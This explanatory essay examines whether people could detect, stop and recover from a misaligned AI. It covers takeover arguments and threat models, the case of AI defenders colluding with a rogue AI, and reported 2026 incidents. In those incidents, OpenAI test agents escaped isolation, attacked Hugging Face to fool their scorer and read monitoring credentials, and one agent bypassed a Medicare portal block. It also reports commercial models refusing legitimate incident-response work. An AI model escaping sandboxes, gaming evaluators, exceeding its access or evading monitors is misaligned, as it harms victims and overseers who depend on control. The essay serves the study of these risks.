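# Can humans resist a misaligned advanced AI? Shutdown, dependence on people, and the capacity for mass destruction

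## What would it mean to resist a misaligned AI?

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and that conflict with human interests. Misalignment can arise without malice or a coding error. Developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour by training it on large amounts of data and rewarding the outputs they prefer, not by writing out rules, so the system's goals can differ from the ones they intended. The control problem is the wider problem of ensuring that people can direct, correct and stop AI systems that may be more capable than they are.

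Much of the work on the control problem concerns prevention, which means better training, tests before release, or a decision not to build the most dangerous systems. Resistance covers everything people do to counter a misaligned AI that is already at work, from detecting it and deciding to act to stopping it and recovering afterwards. Some people think this would be as easy as pulling a plug, and others think it would be hopeless from the start. They disagree partly on substance and partly because they use terms loosely.

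### Losing control, losing power, losing lives

Loss of control is the loosest of the terms. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, applies it to situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. A rogue AI is the system responsible for such a situation.

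Other definitions differ on whether loss of control includes incidents that people can readily reverse. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international panel of experts, adds that there must be "no clear path to regaining control". This requirement nearly settles by definition whether people could recover from a loss of control, because it excludes incidents they can readily reverse. The RAND definition leaves that question open, so it is the better one to use here.

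Disempowerment is the loss of humanity's ability to determine its own future, whether or not anyone dies. One way this could happen is an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power against human wishes. Extinction, the death of everyone, also means disempowerment. Either a takeover or extinction could happen without the other.

Humanity could lose control of its decisions to AI without anyone dying or any system seizing power. Companies, courts and ministries might hand their decisions to AI systems one at a time, because the systems are cheaper and usually better, until nobody remembers how to do the work and nobody can take it back. Kulveit and colleagues, who described this path in 2025 as gradual disempowerment, thought that economies, cultures and states could each drift away from human preferences in this way.

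An AI system that runs a region's electricity might cut the supply in midwinter while pursuing a badly chosen target. Thousands of people might freeze to death before engineers disconnected it the next morning. This would be mass death without a takeover, because humans would have as much control afterwards as before. Another system might seize every government and keep people fed and housed but give them no say in how they are governed, which would be a takeover with few deaths or none.

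*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts incidents by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. It calls mild, easily contained cases "deviation". "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example. The report leaves out disempowerment because its nature is uncertain, so the scale doesn't cover the ministries that quietly hand over their decisions. The scale is useful for the remaining cases because whether a serious incident stays bounded depends largely on resistance.

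### What people have when they have control

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, argue that writers seldom define control before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. The last condition excludes events like the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states.

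They hold that control has four requirements:

- People, or the organisation in question, must be able to set goals and to change them when circumstances change.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They need "requisite variety", a term from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, which means enough capacity to counteract whatever disturbances the surroundings produce.
- The parts of the system must pursue goals that fit the goals of the whole.

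Their recurring example is a delivery company. If a driver decides to steal the parcels and heads for the state line, the truck works and the driver has full control of it, but the company has lost control of its deliveries. People can likewise lose control of a misaligned AI even if nothing in it is broken.

The definition makes control relative to a goal. Chin and colleagues write it as a function f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s for reaching it and returns yes or no. Someone is in control of g if the function returns yes for at least one system available to them. Humanity could therefore fail at the goal "stop this AI" and still succeed at "keep people fed". People can also lose control of a goal without any AI gaining control of anything, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts and they lose control of justice.

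Goals also sit at different levels, and failing at a lower one need not mean failing at a higher one. Chin and colleagues give the example of the *Titanic*, which would have stayed afloat with four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably have brought the passengers to New York alive, though late and cold. Chin and colleagues think preventing all failures is impossible, so they focus on whether people can absorb a failure and rebuild.

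Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below the level of superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and already has. This is true under their definition, but the definition is so broad that, as they accept, it includes missing a train. We can therefore infer little from their conclusion about whether people could defeat a system that was working against them. They aim to strengthen the human systems that people live by, and they set their approach apart from the debate over AI so capable that no strengthening would help. They leave to later research the case in which other parties react to one's moves. A misaligned AI that anticipates its overseers is such a party, so their framework is more useful for describing what people could lose than for predicting whether they could stop such an AI.

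### Four steps, each of which can fail

The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with recovery added at the end, is a natural way to divide up resistance. Chin and colleagues give the ozone layer as an example of humanity doing this well. Scientists detected that industrial chemicals called CFCs were thinning it, governments agreed to ban them, the bans took effect, and the ozone layer has gradually begun to recover. The case is encouraging, but it was easy in an important respect, because a misaligned AI might hide from detection or lobby against restrictions, which CFCs could not do.

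Resisting a misaligned AI starts with detecting it, and detection can fail. Somani and colleagues point out that detection currently depends on developers' own tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with little independent checking, and that a model may behave differently in tests than in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. A gradual loss leaves more time to notice the problem, but there may never be a day when anyone would call it an emergency.

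People who know that an AI is dangerous must still decide whether to act. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and people argued over what to do even after AI agents under test attacked outside organisations in 2026. People who agree on the danger may still hold back because the system is profitable, because a rival would gain if they paused it, or because the AI could threaten destruction in return.

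Then somebody has to stop the system, which may mean ending a program, closing a data centre, or finding and removing copies in several countries. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if the AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

Resistance also includes recovery, which is easy to forget. Switching off the system does not restore a hospital network or a payments company that runs on it. People have to repair the damage, make sure that no copy remains and take back the decisions they had handed over. A society that would starve without its AI systems could not realistically shut them down, even if it had the technical means.

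Because the four steps must all succeed in sequence, decent odds at each can give poor odds overall. If each step worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only about 41% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and real steps are not independent, because early detection makes the later ones easier. People may also get more than one attempt, especially against a weak system.

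Prevention and resistance partly overlap. Engineers who install an off switch before release are preparing for resistance. The limits that Stix and colleagues recommend on what an AI system can reach and what it has permission to do serve both purposes, because they make trouble less likely and leave a system that does go wrong with fewer means to fight back. The distinction still matters, because "we can train AI safely" and "we could stop it if we failed" are separate claims that need separate evidence.

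### Three opponents

Someone who asks whether humanity could stop a misaligned AI has to say which AI. Three cases cover most of the debate.

The mildest case is a single escaped system, about as capable as today's, running on computers without authorisation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (2026) reports that some of the tasks completed by the later Claude Mythos Preview were roughly 16 hours long. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November 2026 update found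 some abilities still improving exponentially, but its staff judged that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues from data on work inside OpenAI and Google that the tasks AI can manage in messy, real conditions are far shorter than such tests suggest.

A more serious opponent would be a large number of AI copies, each roughly as capable as a competent human professional. They would be dangerous because of their numbers and coordination, and because removing one copy would leave the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans, driven by more computing power, more efficient algorithms and better use of models after their initial training. Several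 of the inputs are informal estimates, and more labour does not necessarily mean more power, but the trend makes it reasonable to take seriously an opponent with the workforce of a country. Such a workforce would still depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, unless it had become self-sufficient.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, so arguments about it rest on reasoning and analogy far more than on tests. A superintelligence might hide until resistance had no chance, or find methods that no defender had thought of. People who picture this opponent tend to doubt that the four steps would even begin.

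Much of the disagreement about resistance comes from people picturing different opponents from this list. Someone who pictures a program on rented servers, as a network engineer might, can reasonably say that the hosting company could close the account. Someone who pictures a superintelligence can just as reasonably answer that it would have foreseen this, and neither has refuted the other. Definitions of loss of control also assume different opponents. Stix and colleagues found that some researchers place it at the point where AI becomes more intelligent than humans and others tie it to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". People who have the same opponent in mind still disagree, for instance about how much intelligence can achieve without hands, but their disagreements are narrower than the overall debate suggests.

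### Could it win, and would it try?

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the risk of takeover as the risk that advanced AI "might be misaligned with and able to overpower humanity". The probability of a takeover is the chance that an AI system attempts one multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. With a 10% chance of an attempt and a 90% chance of success, the risk is 9%. If resistance cut the chance of success to 30%, the risk would fall to 3%, even if AI were just as likely to make the attempt.

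The two numbers affect each other. A system that expects to lose has a reason to wait or cooperate, so strong defences may reduce attempts as well as successes. Or they may only delay an attempt until the defences weaken. Whether training produces systems that would try at all is a large subject with its own literature. The question here is whether an AI that does try could win.

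## Could AI overpower humanity at all?

Two arguments suggest that an AI which tried to take control could succeed. The argument from superior ability is that a mind far more capable than any human would find ways to win that people could not foresee. The argument from numbers, which Holden Karnofsky makes in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog Cold Takes, is that AI of about human ability would be enough if there were so much of it that it rivaled humanity in workforce and wealth. Both arguments assume that the AI tries to take control. They need separate treatment because an objection to one often does not apply to the other.

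### The argument from superior ability

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this argument its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky recounts the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom imagined. An AI might design a better AI, break into software across the world, manipulate people, get rich, invent weapons, and plan so well that nobody detected its attempt before it succeeded. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, hold a starker view still, and MIRI's *The Problem* gives the reasoning. It depends on four claims:

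- AI ability does not level off near the human range.
- A large advantage in ability carries over from games to conflict in the real world.
- Faster and better thinking produces better technology soon enough to decide that conflict.
- The AI would hide its strength until it could win, so people would have no chance to strike first.

MIRI argues that AI ability need not level off at the human level. It points to the board game Go, where AI went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add processors to a computer, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. It is unlikely that evolution happened to produce the best mind physics allows.

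The best possible mind might be only slightly better than a human at some tasks. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom" and notes that it varies widely. Tic-tac-toe has none, and forks are already about as good as they can be. Weather is chaotic, so AI probably can't predict it much further ahead than people do. Grace guesses that there is plenty of headroom overall, especially in competitive tasks, where a player only has to be better than the opponent. A struggle for control is a competitive task, so the claim that AI can surpass people in one holds up fairly well.

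Our failure to describe how a superintelligence would defeat humanity is poor evidence that it couldn't. The usual illustration is chess. Stuart Russell, whom MIRI quotes, says that the best chess programs beat any human even when they run on a laptop, and asks his audience to think of the world as a larger chessboard. An amateur playing such a program can't say which move will beat him, but he can say with confidence that he will lose. It is therefore unreasonable to demand a detailed takeover plan before worrying about AI.

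The amateur's confidence, though, comes from an enormous record of games between people and programs, and no such record exists for conflicts between AI and humanity. People disagree about whether calculation helps as much in the world as it does in chess. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that it doesn't. They reason that a forecast's error grows with its time horizon until the forecast is no better than a simple rule of thumb, and that beyond that point extra ability doesn't help. Elaborate weather models, for example, beat simple ones over a few days and then lose their advantage. A plan to take over the world would run for years and involve millions of people who react to it, so Barak and Edelman think most of it would be too far ahead for extra ability to help.

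An AI could get around some of this by planning less far ahead. MIRI observes that Stockfish, a leading chess program, changes its plan whenever its opponent interferes. A system that made slightly better short-term decisions every day might reach a distant goal without having foreseen the route. One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay also objected that the AI needs only one long plan that works, while they have to show that every such plan would fail. Still, an open bid for power is hard to reverse once it has begun, and chance can ruin it. Barak and Edelman have good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would win almost as surely as a chess program does, but that doesn't make it likely to lose.

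MIRI expects technology to decide the contest. It pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about 190 years of thinking in a week. MIRI calls this two hundred years of scientific progress, and compares the resulting conflict to one between a modern army and an 11th-century one.

But research consists partly of waiting for experiments. MIRI accepts this, and remarks that a car a hundred times faster would not let anyone do the shopping a hundred times faster. Some simple arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose that a share *s* of a project's time goes on waiting for the physical world, and that only the remainder speeds up ten-thousandfold. The project as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

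1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ 10,000).

The project's speedup depends almost entirely on *s*, the share of time spent waiting, and very little on how fast the AI thinks. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the project goes about ten times as fast, and if it takes up a hundredth, about a hundred times as fast.

MIRI replies that good thinkers can reduce *s*. Designers of space probes plan carefully and rely on simulations because real tests are slow and expensive, and a very fast mind could treat every project that way. This is plausible in fields with good underlying theory, such as software, but less so where nobody yet knows the facts that a simulation would need. Grace doubts that medicine, for example, would speed up much. Even a tenfold speed-up would be formidable, since it would fit fifty years of research into five, but people would have time to respond that they would not have if the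 research took a week.

MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself undetectable or indispensable until it could secure a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give it complete control of the world. It could prepare several attempts at once, and only one would have to work. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance of success each would give it a 65% chance of at least one success. But more preparations would also give people more chances to detect them. If each of the ten had an independent 10% chance of exposure, people would have a 65% chance of catching at least one.

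### Intelligence is not power

Some critics reject the idea that intelligence leads to control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call "intelligence" a slippery concept and divide it into capability and power. Roughly, capability is what a system can do, and power is how far it can change the world around it. A system might be brilliant at chemistry but have no laboratory, budget or legal right to sign a contract.

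The distinction is a good one, but it leaves open how much power people will give to capable systems. MIRI notes that a superintelligence buried underground with no connections would be harmless but useless, and that people are building AI to have large effects and giving it the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control of that access. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, they do not apply this prediction to superintelligent AI, because they find the idea incoherent as people usually conceive it. They therefore don't explain how people would defeat the superintelligence MIRI describes.

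Grace argues that intelligence alone might achieve little. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary 21st-century American. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from the knowledge, tools and institutions that millions of other people built before him. If humans dominate other animals mainly because of this accumulated culture, that greatly weakens a common argument in introductions to AI risk, which is that humans dominate because they are smarter, so something smarter still will dominate humans.

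Her best example is the Manhattan Project, which took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted scientist of his time, worked on it. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann might save a project like that a lot of work, but nobody should expect it to produce a new class of weapon alone.

Grace adds that intelligence seems to bring people only modest power. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. In the Swedish army entrance test data they use, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and earned 1.9 million kronor a year. Doctors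 scored higher, at about 1.2 standard deviations, but earned 640,000 kronor.

These figures measure differences between people, and a superintelligence would lie far outside that range. Grace anticipates this objection and answers that the human range is wider than it looks. Chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. But Go programs crossed the professional range in about a year, so game results don't establish how long AI would take to cross the human range in other fields. The Swedish data have another weakness, since they suggest that leaders need talents the army did not test, and an AI might have those talents too.

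Grace's argument is strongest against a single system a little smarter than a person. If power belongs to societies, the worry is a society of AIs. She concedes that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and coordinating with one another, and that a group of systems with more total ability than a large population could achieve a great deal.

### The argument from numbers

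Karnofsky describes this case. He assumes that an AI can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, and that its copies, for whatever reason, cooperate to overthrow humanity. He then asks how many copies there could be.

Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it afterwards. Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing power that human-level AI would require, and adjusts them to fit an arrival around 2036. The unit is the FLOP, a single step of computer arithmetic. Training takes 10³⁰ FLOP in total, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Dividing one by the other gives the running time that the training computers could supply:

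10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million years.

The company that trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run about 300 million copies for a year each. By Karnofsky's count, this is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The count doesn't adjust for hours worked. A copy that ran day and night, including weekends, would work more than four times the hours of a full-time employee. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the same hardware.

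The result depends heavily on both inputs. Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run the AI is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training compute is ten times its central estimate of what would be available in 2036. If human-level AI arrived within the next few years, it would have to come from a much smaller training run. The top row below uses his inputs, and the other rows repeat his division with different ones.

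| FLOP to train | FLOP per second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 320 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | about 32 million |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | about 320,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁵ | about 32,000 |

A workforce of 320,000 would be about three times the size of the Manhattan Project's, and one of 32,000 would be about a third of its size. Either would be a serious organisation but not a rival civilisation. An early human-level AI might therefore start out much weaker than Karnofsky's example suggests, and its danger would depend on how quickly it could grow.

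His assumption that training costs far more than running still looks right in 2026, because a developer can train a model once and run it many times. But newer models often do better when they use more computing power on each problem. MIRI mentions OpenAI's o1 as an early model that did more long-term thinking and planning than its predecessors. Copies that think for longer cost more to run, so the same computers support fewer of them. The assumption of rapid growth also looks reasonable, because MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing fast.

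The weakest assumption seems to be that a single system will arrive with all the skills of a remote worker. MIRI itself expects weaker AIs to have a strange mix of abilities above and below the human level, and the dispute over METR's 12-hour tasks is partly about how poorly such tests represent messy work. Running 300 million copies of a model wouldn't fix this, because they would all share its blind spots, whereas a human workforce of that size would include people who were good at what others were bad at.

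Copies also need resources, and Grace notes that AI systems generally don't own anything. Their wages go to their owners, and they can't vote or hold office. Karnofsky thinks they could recruit human allies to hold property for them, or use a company's servers while appearing to work for the company. He admits that their task would be harder because people could unplug them, but thinks a large population would probably find some way to become safe from shutdown. People could keep the population small by running few AI systems, but he argues that this would leave a lot of idle computing power, which a single escaped system could fill with copies of itself.

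Grace also tests the wider case for AI risk by putting corporations in place of AI. Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from humanity's, and a large corporation can do things that no individual can. By the same reasoning, they should have taken over the world, yet people mostly keep them within bounds. She allows that corporations may be different because they consist of people, which seems a large difference. Employees leak documents, go on strike and refuse orders, and they have to live in whatever world their employer creates. A workforce of AI copies that shared a single misaligned goal would have none of these checks. The comparison does show that size and ambition are not enough for a takeover, and that much of Karnofsky's argument depends on the copies' willingness to act together.

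### Small forces that conquered large states

An AI might not need to match humanity's numbers or resources before trying to overpower it. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues this from history in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, which describes three commanders of the early 1500s who defeated much larger powers with a technological lead that was real but not overwhelming. Kokotajlo notes that he is not a historian.

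Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital. Cortés took the emperor hostage, lost the city in a revolt, and captured it for good in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, promised its emperor peace, and seized him when they met. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from states that sometimes had more cannons than he did.

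The obvious objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox swept through Mexico during Cortés's campaign, and Pizarro found the Incas in the middle of both a plague and a civil war. After critics pressed the point, Kokotajlo qualified his claim that small forces can win, adding "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories, but didn't explain what had changed his mind. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without help from plague or civil war. But Afonso had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro and wanted only to hold ports, so his case is the least like a takeover of the three.

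Local allies mattered at least as much. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so the Spanish were roughly 1% of their own side. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a cycle in which a conqueror persuades people to obey, wins a small victory, gains allies from it, and uses them in the next fight. One commenter on the talk replied that the peoples of Mexico were already hostile to one another and sought allies for their own purposes. On this view, the Spanish joined a local war, ended up in control, and then broke their treaties with the allies who had made their victory possible.

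The cases show that a would-be conqueror doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined, which weakens the case for dismissing takeover on those grounds. They are weaker evidence about how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes, and notes that the Aztecs and Incas were the two largest empires in the Americas. Asked about failures, he guessed that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions had wandered and starved, which nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. The conquests also took longer than the captures of emperors suggest. The Inca ruler Manco destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and the Spanish did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

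An AI would lack some of the conquerors' advantages. Pizarro could ambush an emperor in person, and the Portuguese had spent a century taking ports along the African coast before Afonso set out. No AI would have practised taking over the world. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for the missing experience. That is possible, but Grace disputes this step from intelligence to power. An AI would also have advantages the conquerors lacked. Commenters on Kokotajlo's talk observed that no empire has ever covered the world. He named distance and language among the reasons large empires are hard to hold, but neither would hinder a set of AI copies much.

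### Would other AI systems defend people?

People facing a rogue AI would have AI of their own, whereas the Aztecs had no Spanish guns. Barak and Edelman think this changes the contest. They distinguish long-term AI, which pursues goals over years, from short-term AI, which produces work people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. A misaligned long-term AI would have to defeat humans equipped with short-term AI. They compare this to competition between a company run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and doubt that the first would have much of an edge. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections.

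Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term AI is harder to train. If every step of a task carries some risk of a fatal mistake, the chance of reaching a reward shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% risk per step, a system would finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. It would finish a 1,000-step task only about 0.004% of the time, which would leave it almost no rewards to learn from. Judging by METR's 12-hour tasks, developers have since overcome part of this difficulty, but those tasks are still far shorter than the multi-year plans Barak and Edelman had in mind.

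In a footnote, they mention a less comforting precedent from chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a program could beat programs playing alone. Nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human would contribute nothing. A person with tools may therefore keep up for a while and then slow the team down. Grace expects people with tools to do well at large, one-off tasks such as advanced science, and autonomous AI to have the advantage in situations that change quickly. A takeover attempt would probably involve both.

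If tools were not enough, people would need AI systems that could act on their behalf as fast as the attacker. Karnofsky argues that having many AIs controlled by many different people would not create a protective balance of power if the AIs shared goals that humans did not and were willing to work together. He says that what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". That is right if the AIs side against people. But if a rogue system controlled 1% of the world's AI copies and the other 99% were equally able and loyal to people, the numbers would favour people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has called a version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption, because aligned AIs could copy any strategy that worked for misaligned ones.

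AI defenders would have to be trustworthy, but developers would have trained them with much the same methods that produced the misaligned system. MIRI considers it unsound to use AIs that may be misaligned to solve the alignment problem. Defence may be easier than solving alignment, because people can check some of the work. Barak and Edelman point out that verifying an answer is generally easier than finding it, and suggest that AI could help engineers write software with a mathematical proof that it is secure. A defender limited to such work need not be fully trustworthy. But in a live conflict, a defender might have to make thousands of decisions a minute, and people would not have time to review them.

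The defending AIs would also have to be about as strong as the attacker. Kokotajlo thinks an AI could take over a world full of other AIs if it were even slightly better than they were. If a developer's newest and most capable model is the one that goes wrong, the defenders will be older or weaker. They may outnumber it, but they will have to protect every power station and hospital while the attacker chooses its target. They may also have to wait for human permission to act.

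Lastly, the defenders must not collude with the attacker. Copies of the same model are the most likely to collude, because a flaw that misaligned one copy is probably present in all of them. Karnofsky compares the danger to a revolution, in which people who have behaved for years start fighting once they see a chance to win together. AIs from different developers might have conflicting goals, and one misaligned system could benefit from exposing another. But this rivalry might not protect humans. Spain conquered the Aztecs and the Incas even though Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him and Pizarro's men fought a civil war during the conquest of Peru.

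These requirements are hard to meet together. An AI strong enough to match a rogue one is likely to be closely related to it, which makes shared flaws and collusion more likely. An older or unrelated model is safer but may be weaker. People who could not tell the loyal systems from the others might have to switch them all off, and would then have no AI to help them against any copies that had escaped.

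## Would people notice and agree to act in time?

Any defence against a rogue AI, with or without help from loyal AI systems, begins only when people notice a problem and agree to act on it. Two incidents in 2026 provide evidence of how long this can take. In both, OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation's computers. Agents are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The damage was small, and the organisations involved have since released unusually detailed timelines.

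### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that it meant to keep off the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The three investigators, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI could redact their report, but they wrote that the report discloses any important redactions.

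According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the open internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face fought them off without knowing whose they were. The last recorded action came on the afternoon of July 13, after the security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). That was about two and a half days after the first compromise.

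It is less clear when Hugging Face first noticed. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, gives the date as "earlier this week", which suggests July 13. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which suggests July 11.

OpenAI took longer. Its monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19, eleven and a half days after the agents reached the internet, and staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. Separate activity by agents inside OpenAI's own systems set off the alert, not the attack on Hugging Face. Two days before the alert, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. The two companies compared evidence on July 20 and realised they were probably investigating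 the same incident. OpenAI began containing it that day and disclosed its role on July 21.

The hours between the alert and the shutdown also mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI's timeline places this in the middle of those hours. An AI trying to hide its actions from its overseers might have used those credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

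OpenAI had also had earlier warnings. Around May 26, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led responders to the cyberattack test, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline and closed the gaps they knew of, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. By July 19, about eight weeks had passed since someone at OpenAI first saw the behaviour.

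The advice of June 27 is more excusable than it seems in hindsight, because people who monitor AI agents see a lot of odd behaviour, most of it harmless, and stopping work every time would be expensive. Suppose that one run in 10,000 involves a serious loss of control, and that an alarm catches 99% of these but also goes off in 1% of harmless runs. A million runs would then produce 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so someone who ignored an alarm would be right about 99% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why an alarm alone may not persuade anyone to stop a valuable project. The excuse is much weaker for July 5, when responders had already confirmed a serious compromise.

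Hugging Face's response suggests that AI can help defenders. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and its analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job the company would have expected to take days. But the commercial models it tried first blocked much of the work, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Defenders with capable AI systems may therefore find, in the middle of an attack, that safeguards prevent those systems from helping.

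### The Medicare portal

The second case came to light much more slowly. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the block and retrieved both public and non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

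Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government later released. The agent entered the portal early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, during a review of past agent activity that the company began after the attack on Hugging Face. On September 10, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The agency's staff confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on September 19, and the public heard about it on September 24.

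The table counts the days from the first unauthorised access in each case.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised access | July 11 | June 19 |
| OpenAI discovers that its agents were responsible | July 20 (9 days) | by August 12 (at most 54 days) |
| OpenAI tells the organisation affected | July 20 (9 days) | September 10 (83 days) |
| Containment | July 13 by Hugging Face (2 days), July 20 by OpenAI (9 days) | September 15 (88 days) |
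| The public learns of OpenAI's role | July 21 (10 days) | September 24 (97 days) |

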